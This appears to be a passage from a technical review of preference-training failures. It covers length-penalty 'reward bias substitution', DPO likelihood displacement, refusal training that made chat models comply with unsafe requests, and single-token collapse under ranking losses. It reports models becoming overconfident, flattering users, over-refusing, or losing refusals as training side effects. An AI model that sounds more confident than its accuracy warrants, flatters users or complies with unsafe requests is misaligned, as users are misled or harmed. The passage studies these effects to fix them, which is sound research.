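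Training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence unchanged, so GRPO alone did not cause the damage. At $\lambda=8$ the changes in all four TriviaQA measures were statistically significant. At $\lambda=4$ the changes were in the same direction but at or near the limit of what can be established with four seeds. The size of the accuracy loss is uncertain even at $\lambda=8$, with a 95% interval from 0.29 to 0.52.

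Lamparth and colleagues describe the result as pressure moving from length to confidence, but accuracy fell by 0.15 while stated confidence rose by only 0.04.

Their explanation starts with reward models' bias toward confident answers. Leng and colleagues (2025) found that reward models score the same answer higher when it comes with a higher stated confidence, and Fein and colleagues (2026) found that reward models can rank a hedged correct answer below a confident wrong one. Hedges such as "probably" and "it depends" also make an answer longer, so a length penalty adds to any deduction the reward model already makes for them.

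This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it directly, because Lamparth and colleagues did not measure whether the reward model's scores depended more on confidence in the penalized model's answers. It also fits the rise in confidence better than the fall in accuracy, since trivia answers are only a few words long, which leaves little to cut.

They did not count refusals either, though they think an increase unlikely. A discrepancy in the table suggests that refusals are worth checking. At $\lambda=8$, the gap between mean confidence and accuracy is 0.43 but the calibration error is 0.41, and calibration error cannot be smaller than that gap when both figures come from the same answers. Some replies probably counted towards one measure and not the other, as would happen if the model gave no usable probability. If those replies also counted as wrong, part of the accuracy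 loss would be due to the model not following the format.

The experiment covers one small model, one reward model and one training dataset, and a single model judged all the trivia answers. In one loosely similar case, Miao and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of penalty with PPO on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The win rate still declined late in training, and they traced the remaining trouble to over-cautious refusals. They gave examples of these refusals but did not compare how often they occurred with and without the penalty.

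A length penalty might also encourage flattery by favoring responses that endorse the user. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 responses by eight models to Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. After adjusting for model and post, responses that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. In the GRPO runs, however, the model's tendency to abandon an answer when the user pushed back did not change significantly.

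### Removed, relocated or overcorrected

They call what happened at $\lambda=8$ "reward bias substitution", meaning that a correction aimed at one bias changes another and does not improve the answers. To define it, they compare the model trained with the correction to the model trained without it. They check whether the true reward, which is the quality developers care about, went up or down, and whether any other spurious feature changed. A feature is spurious if the true reward does not depend on it once the prompt and the other features are fixed.

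| Change in true reward | Other spurious features unchanged | Some other spurious feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| None | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Down | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The GRPO run at $\lambda=8$ counts as harmful substitution if we measure the true reward by TriviaQA accuracy, but it would look neutral if we used MMLU accuracy instead.

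Overcorrection can have two causes, which call for different remedies. The penalty may be too large, or length may have carried real information that no penalty should remove. Lamparth and colleagues propose applying a fraction of the correction and checking whether any smaller correction improves the true reward. The run at $\lambda=4$ applied half the correction and gave no evidence that this was better than applying none.

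Length corrections whose size is estimated from data form another category. Such a correction may work when estimated from human judgments but fail when estimated from an AI judge's labels, even with the same reward model and starting model.

### Why a fixed test set cannot tell these outcomes apart

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers to see whether it still ranks them well and whether its rewards no longer correlate with length. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no evaluation score of this kind can distinguish successful mitigation from contaminated success, substitution or overcorrection.

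The proof represents an answer by three numbers: its length $\phi_1$, expressed confidence $\phi_2$ and quality $\phi_3$. The true reward is $\phi_3$. The learned reward is $\phi_1+\phi_2+\phi_3$, and the correction removes $\phi_1$ from it. In the test set, the three numbers are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1.

The next example uses four starting models whose answers also have mean 0 and variance 1 on each number. The models differ in $\rho_{12}$, the correlation between length and confidence, and $\rho_{13}$, the correlation between length and quality. Confidence and quality are uncorrelated in all four.

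If the three features are normally distributed, a reward with weights $c$ on them moves the mean answer at the RLHF optimum to $\Sigma c/\beta$, where $\Sigma$ is their correlation matrix. Rewarding length therefore also moves every feature that correlates with length. Removing length from the reward undoes that movement, changing mean confidence by $-\rho_{12}/\beta$ and mean quality by $-\rho_{13}/\beta$.

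| $\rho_{12}$ | $\rho_{13}$ | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1/2 | 0 | $+1/(2\beta)$ | Successful mitigation |
| 1/2 | −1/2 | $-1/(2\beta)$ | $+1/(2\beta)$ | Contaminated success |
| 1/2 | $\delta$ | $-1/(2\beta)$ | $-\delta/\beta$ | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 | $-1/(2\beta)$ | Overcorrection |

The number $\delta$ is small and positive. The test set, the learned reward, the correction and the true reward are identical in all four rows, so every score computed from them is identical too. Knowing the exact quality of every test answer doesn't help, because the outcome depends on correlations in the starting model, and the test set contains no information about them. Two developers could download the same corrected reward model and see the same benchmark result, yet one could end up with a better model and the other with a worse one.

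Confidence falls in the harmful substitution row, whereas it rose in the GRPO experiment. The definition counts a change in either direction, so it is broader than the word "substitution" suggests. With $\rho_{12}$ set to −1/2, confidence rises instead, and the rest of the algebra is the same. That value describes a starting model whose shorter answers tend to be more confident, as one would expect if hedging adds length.

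The theorem covers fixed test sets that differ from the starting model's output. If the test answers are instead sampled from the starting model and $\beta$ is known, a developer can reweight them to estimate what the trained model would write. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favors answers that the starting model rarely gives.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove the converse, that measuring true reward and every spurious feature on the outputs of both trained models is enough to identify the outcome. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since the outcomes are defined by those measurements. Measuring every spurious feature is difficult in practice, and a developer who tracks only length, confidence and flattery would not detect a shift into refusals.

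### Corrections that pass one test and fail another

The gap also appears with real reward models. Huang and colleagues (2025) correct for length by fitting a smooth curve of reward against length across a whole set of answers and subtracting it. Lamparth and colleagues applied this correction to five reward models and used each one to pick the best of 64 answers to each prompt. The average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 when all prompts were pooled, but rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116, among answers to the same prompt.

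Picking the best answer compares only answers to the same prompt, so the second correlation is what matters there. With one reward model, accuracy on grade-school maths problems fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. Most effects were small. On general questions, the corrected picks won 48.2% to 51.2% of length-adjusted comparisons with the uncorrected ones.

Fein and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *Reward Bias Substitution*, use a different correction that did better. They remove a direction associated with length from the reward model's internal activations. This reduced the correlation within prompts for all five reward models on the general questions. The corrected picks won more than half of the comparisons for four of the models and 46.2% for the fifth.

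Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training, looking for the measurements that their theorem requires. Five works, including the length-balanced data of Singhal and colleagues and the R-DPO penalty of Park and colleagues, had at least one setting in which the true reward fell. For Huang and Fein, also among the five, the evidence comes from the new experiments rather than the original papers. Another twelve works reported better outputs without checking enough other features to rule out substitution. The remaining thirteen, including SimPO and SamPO, did not isolate the correction's effect on output quality.

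None of the 30 supplied the full evidence for a successful mitigation. That standard is demanding, and a method that missed it did not necessarily fail. Several of the twelve raised length-controlled win rates considerably while shortening answers. But none of the 30 measured how confident the trained model's answers sounded, the feature that changed in the GRPO experiment.

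## Preferred answers that become less likely during training

Under DPO, likelihood displacement can become very large. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives an extreme case, in which GPT-2 Medium, a small older model, was trained for 1,000 passes through 100 pairs from HH. Between the end of the first pass and the end of training, the average log-probability fell from −247.2 to −308.3 for the chosen responses and from −258.9 to −436.9 for the rejected ones. The gap between them grew from 11.7 to 128.6, a large improvement under the loss, even though a typical chosen response became about $e^{61}$ times less likely. Real models are not trained for that long on so little data, but both averages were already falling well before the end.

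Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, introduced the term. By their definition, displacement has occurred if training lowered the preference loss and also lowered the average log-probability of the chosen responses:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal D|}\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in\mathcal D}\log\pi_{\text{after}}(y_w\mid x)\;<\;\frac{1}{|\mathcal D|}\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in\mathcal D}\log\pi_{\text{before}}(y_w\mid x)$$

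$\mathcal D$ is the set of training pairs. The same comparison on a single pair shows whether displacement has occurred for that pair. Since probabilities add up to one, any probability the chosen response loses must go to other responses. Razin and colleagues call the displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

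### A loss of zero with the chosen answer at 0.2

*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) gives a minimal example. A prompt has three possible answers, and the dataset contains one comparison, in which $y_1$ is preferred to $y_2$, and no rating of $y_3$.

| Model | $y_1$ (chosen) | $y_2$ (rejected) | $y_3$ (unrated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
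| A model with zero DPO loss | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| The model with zero SFT loss | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The DPO loss approaches zero as the ratio of $y_1$'s probability to $y_2$'s grows without limit. Once $y_2$ has zero probability, the loss is the same however the rest is split between $y_1$ and $y_3$, as long as $y_1$ has some. The SFT loss reaches zero only when $y_1$ has all the probability.

The example proves that the DPO loss permits displacement, but training might still never cause it. Suppose the model stored a separate score for each answer and turned the three scores into probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates them and divides by their sum. A DPO step would then raise the score of $y_1$, lower that of $y_2$ by the same amount and leave that of $y_3$ unchanged, so the chosen answer would always become more likely. After a change of 1 in each direction, the probabilities would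 be about 0.59, 0.05 and 0.36. In a language model, however, all answers depend on the same parameters, so a step that makes $y_2$ less likely can also make $y_1$ less likely.

### How training on "No" over "Never" can produce "Yes"

Razin and colleagues looked for displacement in the simplest setting they could build. Each model read statements from the Persona dataset and replied with one token to show whether it agreed. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens for one epoch, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The probabilities below are averages over ten runs with different prompts, at the point in training where the fall was largest.

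| Model | Training pair | Probability of the chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space; several spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other spellings of "no"; "yes" and "Yeah" |
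| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure"; "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

The largest fall in the table, from 0.99 to 0.03, was harmless because "yes" and "Yes" give the reader the same answer. The size of a fall is therefore a poor guide to the damage. The reversals of meaning came from pairs whose two tokens have similar meanings, such as "No" and "Never". Earlier work attributed displacement to limited model capacity, long answers, large datasets or the SFT stage. Razin and colleagues' setting shows that neither long answers nor large datasets are necessary for displacement, and they found similar results without the SFT stage and with IPO in place of DPO.

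Their explanation begins with how a model picks its next token. The network turns the text so far into a vector $h$, called the hidden embedding. Every token $z$ in the vocabulary has its own vector $W_z$, called its unembedding, and the token's score is the inner product of $W_z$ and $h$. When both answers are one token long, a DPO step moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}$. This changes the score of any other token $z$ in proportion to $\langle W_z,\,W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}\rangle$.

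Suppose unembedding vectors had only one dimension, with "Yes" at +1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. Then "No" minus "Never" is +1. A step of that size changes the score of "Yes" by +1, of "No" by −1 and of "Never" by −2. The score of "No" rises relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but the score of "Yes" rises relative to both. The same principle applies to real unembeddings, which have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. When two tokens have much in common, subtracting one vector from the other removes what they share, and the remainder may point towards a very different token.

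### A similarity score for finding the harmful pairs

For answers of many tokens, Razin and colleagues' analysis leads to a score that they call centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. Let $a$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings over all positions of the chosen response, and $b$ the same sum for the rejected one. Then

$$\text{CHES}=\langle a,b\rangle-\|a\|^2$$

and a higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response. If $b$ is perpendicular to $a$, the score is $-\|a\|^2$. If the sums are equal it is zero, and if $b=2a$ it is $+\|a\|^2$. The embeddings come from the model that is about to be trained, so the same pair can be harmless for one model and harmful for another. Computing the scores takes one pass over the dataset.

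The derivation assumes that training can adjust each hidden embedding freely, and it sets some coefficients to one because they are mostly positive in practice, so the score needs an empirical check. Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES, took 512 pairs from around each of five points between the lowest and highest scores, and trained a model on each subset separately. The ranking matched the degree of displacement exactly for OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. Training on the low-scoring subsets even made the chosen responses more likely. Displacement was not predicted by two simpler measures of similarity, the edit distance between the texts and the inner product of their last embeddings.

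The CHES score also depends on response length. In Llama-3-8B, more than 99% of the inner products between embeddings of different UltraFeedback responses are positive, so extra tokens in the rejected response tend to raise the score. Keeping only low-scoring pairs would leave mostly pairs with a longer chosen response, which would add to the length bias that R-DPO and SamPO are designed to correct. Razin and colleagues filter with a length-normalized version of the score.

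### Refusal training that made models comply

In the more practical experiment, Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse unsafe requests more often. Both models already refused most of them. Each model wrote two answers to every unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench collection, and a judge model labeled each answer as a refusal or not. If only one answer was a refusal, it counted as preferred. If both or neither were refusals, a reward model chose the preferred answer.

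After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts had fallen from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. Nothing in the data rewarded helpfulness, so the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness cannot explain the drop.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. Two refusals of the same request differ mostly in wording, so these pairs are close to style-only pairs. Training on the difference in wording made refusal, which the two answers had in common, less likely. The refusal rate also fell when Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs of compliant answers. This result fits the account less well, since the probability lost by compliant answers could just as easily have gone to refusals. Perhaps it mostly went to other compliant answers.

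Razin and colleagues then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores. DPO on these pairs prevented the drop and raised the refusal rate more than adding an SFT term to the loss did. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusals fell again when more were kept. Having to discard at least 85% of a dataset is a major drawback. The alternative is to collect better pairs. Training on a set of human-labeled answers written by a range of models caused no displacement, even without filtering.

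### Similar pairs, entangled gradients and squeezing

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why preferred responses become less likely, including their similarity to the rejected ones. Yuan and colleagues (2025) prove that margin-based losses entangle the gradients of the two responses, so their probabilities tend to move together. Ren and Sutherland (2025) describe a squeezing effect, in which lowering the probability of rejected tokens shifts probability to the tokens that were already most likely.

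The entanglement account can be written in one line. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. A small DPO step on their pair changes the log-probability of the chosen response by an amount proportional to

$$\|g_w\|^2-\langle g_w,g_l\rangle$$

so the chosen response becomes less likely when the inner product exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$. With the sign reversed, this has the same form as CHES, with gradients in place of summed embeddings. Similarity and entanglement are therefore best read as one explanation at two levels.

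*DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measured the inner product for a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the UltraFeedback test set and found it positive in 71.4% of pairs. A step on a pair can make its chosen response less likely only if the inner product is positive, but a positive value doesn't guarantee this, so it happens in at most 71.4% of pairs. The paper also quotes UltraFeedback items that show how alike the two responses can be. One prefers "Dan, the protagonist, got a coke out of the cooler" to "Dan got coke out of the cooler". In another, both responses are "Female." The identical pair has no effect on training, because its two texts cancel out of the loss.

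Squeezing follows from the softmax. When a training step lowers one answer's log-probability by changing the scores, every other answer's score rises in proportion to its own current probability. In the three-answer example, pushing down $y_2$ alone raises the score of $y_1$ by 0.3 and that of $y_3$ by 0.5, so $y_3$, already the most likely answer, gains the most. Pushing $y_1$ up at the same time cancels the gain of $y_3$. In real answers, the two pushes act on the same context only until the texts first differ. After that, the model predicts each response's tokens from different preceding text, and nothing directly offsets the squeezing within the rejected response.

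Yin and colleagues looked for this pattern in three code models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. They trained the models on 2,500 examples and tracked the average log-probability of several kinds of answer every 100 updates. Under SFT, the chosen answers became more likely. Under DPO, every kind of answer they tracked became less likely, including variants similar to the chosen one, while the model's own most likely output became more likely. Running SFT before DPO did not prevent this.

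Squeezing moves the lost probability to the answer that was previously most likely, whereas the geometry of unembeddings can move it to the opposite of the chosen answer. Both effects can occur in the same run. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes squeezing as one of three patterns. In the second, the chosen and rejected answers both become less likely. In the third, answers that were already improbable lose a disproportionate amount of probability.

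### When displacement costs content

DPO has improved many chat models despite displacement, and the damage is often hard to find. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) offer a reason in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback and measured how much the log-probability of each token changed. Most changes were between −2.5 and +2.5, but the token that fell most in each response typically fell by about 10. A fall of that size in one token makes the whole response about 22,000 times less likely. If the token was an unusual word choice, the model has lost one phrasing but can still convey the same content in another.

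Yin and colleagues argue that the effect of making preferred answers less likely depends on the task. If a program passes all its tests, no other program can be more correct, so moving probability away from it brings no benefit and may make a failing program more likely. If the goal is speed, a faster program than the preferred one may exist, and moving probability away from the preferred one might lead the model to it. They predicted that SFT alone would do best on correctness, security and the removal of bad coding habits, and that SFT followed by DPO would do best on efficiency, complexity and conciseness. They report that experiments on all six tasks matched these predictions.

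The harm from displacement seems to depend less on whether a correct answer is easy to check than on what else the model is likely to write. Many different programs can pass the same tests, and a shift from one passing program to another does no harm. In the three-answer example, the 0.8 probability on $y_3$ is harmful only if $y_3$ is wrong. Displacement should be most dangerous when few answers are right and the model is likely to produce wrong ones. It should therefore be more dangerous for a question about a date, which has one right answer and hundreds of similar wrong ones, than for an open request for advice, which has many good answers. It should also be dangerous when the preferred answer is a refusal, because the obvious alternative is to comply with the request.

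### Remedies within the loss

The oldest remedy adds an SFT term on the chosen response. DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a penalty only when the chosen response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. Im and colleagues compared both with a remedy of their own, N-DPO, which holds the combined probability of the two responses steady:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{N-DPO}}=\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}+\lambda\left(\log\frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\bar\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)+\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)^2$$

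The bars mark length-normalized probabilities, and the DPO term is also length-normalized. If the two responses start at 0.3 each and move to 0.45 and 0.15, their sum is unchanged and the penalty is zero. If both probabilities fall, the penalty grows. The penalty's gradient acts mainly on the least likely tokens, where much of the displacement occurs.

The table shows the results of training three models on UltraFeedback for one epoch. The first figure in each cell is the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2. The second is the change in average score on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning, in percentage points.

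| Method | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | OLMo-7B-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.2% | 18.8% | 4.5% |
| DPO | 23.7%, −2.8 | 21.7%, −3.3 | 9.0%, −1.6 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 20.1%, +3.9 | 4.1%, +0.5 | 2.7%, −4.9 |
| DPO-Positive | 18.2%, +0.8 | 15.9%, +1.4 | 4.4%, +1.3 |
| N-DPO | 25.5%, −1.0 | 25.0%, +3.0 | 9.9%, +0.7 |

DPO-Positive preserved the test scores but left the win rates at or below their starting values. The SFT term gave Mistral good test scores but Llama a poor win rate. One possible reason is that other models wrote the UltraFeedback responses, and imitating them shifts an already polished chat model towards their style. N-DPO improved on DPO in all six comparisons. The same penalty gave mixed results with SimPO. It raised OLMo's win rate from 5.2% to 8.7%, but that model lost 4.8 points on the tests, compared with 0.7 under ordinary SimPO.

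Another approach replaces the KL divergence from which DPO is derived. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) prove that the same DPO loss can be derived from a problem that penalizes drift from the reference model only on answers in the dataset. The KL penalty corresponds to the function $t\log t$, where $t=\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is an answer's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model. This function is smallest at $t=1/e$, or about 0.37. If some unrated answer has at least as high a reward as the answers in the dataset, the solution to that problem reduces every answer in the dataset to at most 37% of its reference probability. The objective itself can therefore make preferred answers less likely, in addition to the effect of shared parameters.

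SquaredPO, an alternative to DPO, uses $(\log t)^2/2$, which is smallest at $t=1$, where a response's probability equals its reference probability. This replaces DPO's term $\beta\log t$ in the loss with $\beta(\log t)/t$. If the chosen response falls to a tenth of its reference probability, the term drops to $-23\beta$ instead of $-2.3\beta$, so the loss penalizes the fall much more strongly. The rejected response's term changes in the same way, so a smaller fall in that response's probability is enough to reach the same margin.

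Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TL;DR for four epochs and tracked the chosen responses that became less likely in the first epoch. Under DPO, 99.99% of these responses became less likely again in the second epoch, compared with 10.91% under SquaredPO. For Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, the figures were 93.72% and 25.56%. Chosen responses still became less likely on average under SquaredPO, but by less than under DPO.

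| Epochs | SquaredPO win rate against the starting model | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 34.7% |

SquaredPO prevents the damage from long training, but its win rate never rose much above 50%, so in this experiment it mostly preserved the starting model. After a single epoch, DPO was slightly ahead, within the margin of error. Pipano and colleagues used standard DPO settings and did not tune them for SquaredPO, so it may be able to do better than these results show.

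DPO-Shift, a method from Yang and colleagues, multiplies the rejected response's term in the loss by a number below one. A smaller number leaves the chosen response more likely but reduces its margin over the rejected one, so the model learns the preference less strongly. They recommend a number close to one, and report that DPO-Shift then outperforms DPO on a chat benchmark and in direct comparisons.

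### Using similar pairs differently

Filtering discards pairs that may still be useful for training. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sort UltraFeedback pairs by the difference between the two responses' ratings. This difference is below 1.0 for about half the pairs. DPO on 5,000 pairs with large differences gave better win rates than DPO on 5,000 with small ones. Their method, MixDPO, therefore trains first with DPO on the pairs with larger differences, then with SFT on the chosen responses from the 7,387 pairs whose ratings differ by less than 0.5. MixDPO outperformed DPO on three benchmarks scored by model judges.

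Two quite different answers can be equally good, so a small difference in ratings does not imply a high CHES score. MixDPO's gain is therefore only indirect evidence about displacement. Its approach is still appealing for style training, because when two answers have the same content, imitating the better-phrased one avoids making that content less likely. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, keep the comparison but avoid the margin loss. They try small random changes to the model, note which ones make the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and combine these into an update. They report higher length-controlled win rates on several model families, and their measurements on individual pairs suggest less displacement.

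### A shared shift that ends in one repeated token

Displacement can go much further than swapping one answer for another. In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) trained models until some could only repeat a single token, an extreme form of mode collapse. Throughout training, the models appeared excellent at ranking good responses above bad ones.

Li and colleagues' main objective, per-token ranking, trains the model to put a list of responses in the right order, using SimPO's per-token score without the constant $\gamma$. They trained Llama-2-7B on 5,383 lists of four responses to driving situations, ranked by how severe the physical consequences would be. After three passes over these lists, the model gave the best response the highest score in 99.5% of 600 unseen lists. But 96% of the responses it generated were degenerate, and most of those repeated the string "textt". That token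 had received 89% of the probability the model had moved away from its original predictions on rejected responses. Li and colleagues call such a token a vocabulary well.

Repeating the training on 17 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters caused 14 to collapse within six times the original training budget. Twelve of these ended up repeating a single token, while Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-9B cycled through forms of "collision" and "crash". Of the three that did not collapse, Phi-3-mini and Gemma-2-2B were trained for at most three times the original budget, and only Llama-3.2-3B stayed fluent at six times.

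The cause they identify is a shift in the model's final hidden embeddings. At each position $t$ of a response, they subtracted the original model's embedding from the trained model's to get $\Delta h_t$, and averaged the result over positions and responses:

$$\bar b=\text{mean}(\Delta h_t),\qquad \Delta h_t=\bar b+r_t$$

The average $\bar b$ is the common-mode offset, and $r_t$ is the remainder specific to each position. The offsets for chosen and rejected responses pointed in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities of 0.83 to 0.996. In four collapsing runs, adding the offset to the original model lowered both scores by 15 to 65 nats per token but changed the margin between them by only 0.2 to 2.7 nats. One nat is a factor of $e$ in probability. The offset can therefore grow with almost no effect on a ranking loss.

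Four interventions tested whether the offset causes the collapse or merely accompanies it.

- Adding $\bar b$ alone to the original model's embeddings made the well the top token at nearly every position of the rejected responses. Adding only $r_t$ rarely did.
- Subtracting the offset from the embeddings when computing the rejected responses' part of the loss prevented the well in the main Llama-2 setting.
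- Injecting the offset into an untrained copy made the well dominate on every held-out prompt. Random directions of the same length had no such effect.
- Subtracting half of the offset's contribution to the token scores of a collapsed model reduced degenerate samples from 100% to 0% on 60 prompts.

Together, these tests are strong evidence that the offset causes the damage. The damage also depends on the offset rather than on any particular token, since the model collapsed onto a different token when Li and colleagues removed the part of the offset that favored the well. The last test only partly repaired the model, which wrote normal text but did not use the answer format of the training data.

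### Why ordinary DPO did not collapse

A well can form only when the offset raises a token's score by more than the original model's preference for its own top token. Li and colleagues call the ratio of the first quantity to the second the dose. Across 510 training snapshots, no well dominated most rejected positions when the median dose was below one. A dose above one does not guarantee a well, since Llama-3.2-3B reached 2.75 and stayed fluent.

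How far the dose rises depends on when the loss gradient becomes negligible. The gradient of a logistic loss never reaches zero, but it falls to about 1% of its initial weight once the scaled margin reaches 5. Per-token ranking with $\beta=0.12$ reaches that point at $5/0.12\approx42$ nats per token. DPO sums log-probabilities over the whole response, which averaged 182 tokens here, so with $\beta=0.1$ it reaches that point at only $5/(0.1\times182)\approx0.3$ nats per token. Li and colleagues call this per-token margin the demand of the loss. They trained models with several objectives on the same UltraFeedback pairs and used a reward model to compare each run's samples with those of its starting model.

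| Objective and starting model | Training budget | Demand (nats) | Dose | Degenerate samples | Wins over starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking, Llama-2 base | 1× | 42 | 1.92 | 99% | 25% |
| The same with a reference model | 1× | 42 | 1.91 | 99% | 26% |
| SimPO with LoRA, Llama-2 base | 1× | 2.4 | 0.29 | 0.7% | 7% |
| SimPO on all weights, Llama-2 base | 3× | 2.4 | 1.29 | 80% | 7% |
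| SimPO on all weights, Llama-3.1 base | 3× | 2.4 | 1.30 | 86% | 3% |
| SimPO on all weights, fine-tuned Llama-3 | 1× | 3.0 | 0.15 | 1.3% | 63% |
| SimPO on all weights, fine-tuned Llama-3 | 3× | 3.0 | 0.19 | 0% | 34% |
| DPO with LoRA, Llama-2 base | 1× | 0.3 | 0.08 | 3% | 68% |
| DPO with LoRA, Llama-2 base | 3× | 0.3 | 0.12 | 1% | 66% |

Summing log-probabilities over tokens protected DPO against the drop in likelihood of preferred answers, though it also ties DPO's implicit reward to length. The reference model was not the source of this protection, since adding one to a per-token ranking objective changed almost nothing. SimPO averages over tokens instead, which allows a much larger change per token at the usual settings.

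SimPO collapsed when training began from base models, ran for three times the budget and updated all the weights. When training began from a fine-tuned model, as in the original SimPO work, the model did not collapse into repetition, but quality still fell sharply with the longer training. SimPO with LoRA shows the same kind of damage. Only 0.7% of its samples counted as degenerate, but many of the others were strings of unrelated words, and the reward model scored the original model's sample higher on about nine prompts in ten. A low demand does not prevent this loss of quality without repetition, which also occurred in per-token ranking with a larger $\beta$.

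Remedies that act on response probabilities did not remove the well. An SFT term, N-DPO's regularizer and DPO-Positive each left 71–81% of the displaced probability on one rare token when tested on Llama-2 with the driving lists and three times the budget. All three runs used the high-demand ranking loss, so they don't contradict N-DPO's good results with ordinary DPO. With the SFT term, only 2% of samples were degenerate, because the well moved to positions after the end of the answer. Li and colleagues' remedy subtracts the offset inside the loss and penalizes its size or its effect on token scores. It prevented wells in the four base models they tried at up to three times the budget, with little loss of ranking accuracy.

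### Better ranking, worse writing

Ranking accuracy on held-out pairs did not reveal these problems. Li and colleagues compared 17 Llama-2 runs on UltraFeedback, using one sample per run for each of 300 unseen prompts. The more accurately a run ranked held-out responses, the less often its samples scored higher than the base model's under a reward model (rank correlation −0.78, or −0.79 with a second reward model). DPO runs ranked 63–64% of pairs correctly and won 66–68% of comparisons with the base model under the first reward model. SimPO, training all weights at three times the budget, ranked 76% of pairs correctly but won 7% of comparisons.

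The 17 runs use a mix of objectives, several of which Li and colleagues knew to be destructive, so the correlation does not mean that better ranking generally makes a model write worse. The two SimPO runs from the fine-tuned Llama-3 are a cleaner comparison because they share an objective and a starting model and differ mainly in training length. The longer run had higher ranking accuracy than the shorter one (75% versus 67%) but a lower win rate over the starting model (34% versus 63%).

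## Teaching new facts with answer pairs that differ mostly in style

Razin and colleagues' models refused less after training on pairs of refusals, because both responses in each pair contained the behavior that training was meant to strengthen. Training can make models less likely to state correct facts for the same reason. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) taught models new facts and then trained them on pairs whose rejected responses were mostly correct. They ran DPO, IPO, KTO, SamPO and a corrected version of DPO on the same data, which makes this the closest comparison so far of how the objective affects content when pairs differ mainly in style.

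### Correct answers on the rejected side

The training has two stages. The first is continued pretraining, which trains a finished model to predict the next token in documents that contain the new facts. The main experiment used 265 articles from QuALITY, a benchmark of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. A few hundred articles vary too little in phrasing for this to work well, so Yamamoto and Kawahara followed EntiGraph, an earlier method that generates many passages explaining how the people, places and things in an article are related. After training on 449 million tokens of these passages, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 56.21% of 4,609 four-option questions correctly without seeing the articles, compared with 41.24% before.

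The second stage uses preference pairs to help the model retrieve what it has stored. GPT-5-mini wrote 26,291 questions about the articles, each with a short piece of reasoning and a correct answer. The reasoning and answer form the chosen response, and the model's own attempt at the question is the rejected one. Each question appears once with answer options and once without, giving 52,582 pairs. The pairs are meant to suppress the model's mistakes, which are easy to collect by sampling.

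But the model had already learned much of the material, and about two thirds of its attempts were right. One question asks how Charlie, the last man on Earth, responds to the Chrysler Building in a ruined city. The chosen response takes 76 words to reach option C, that the building's grandeur seems hollow to him without living people. The model's attempt takes 116 words to reach the same option for much the same reason, but DPO would still train against it.

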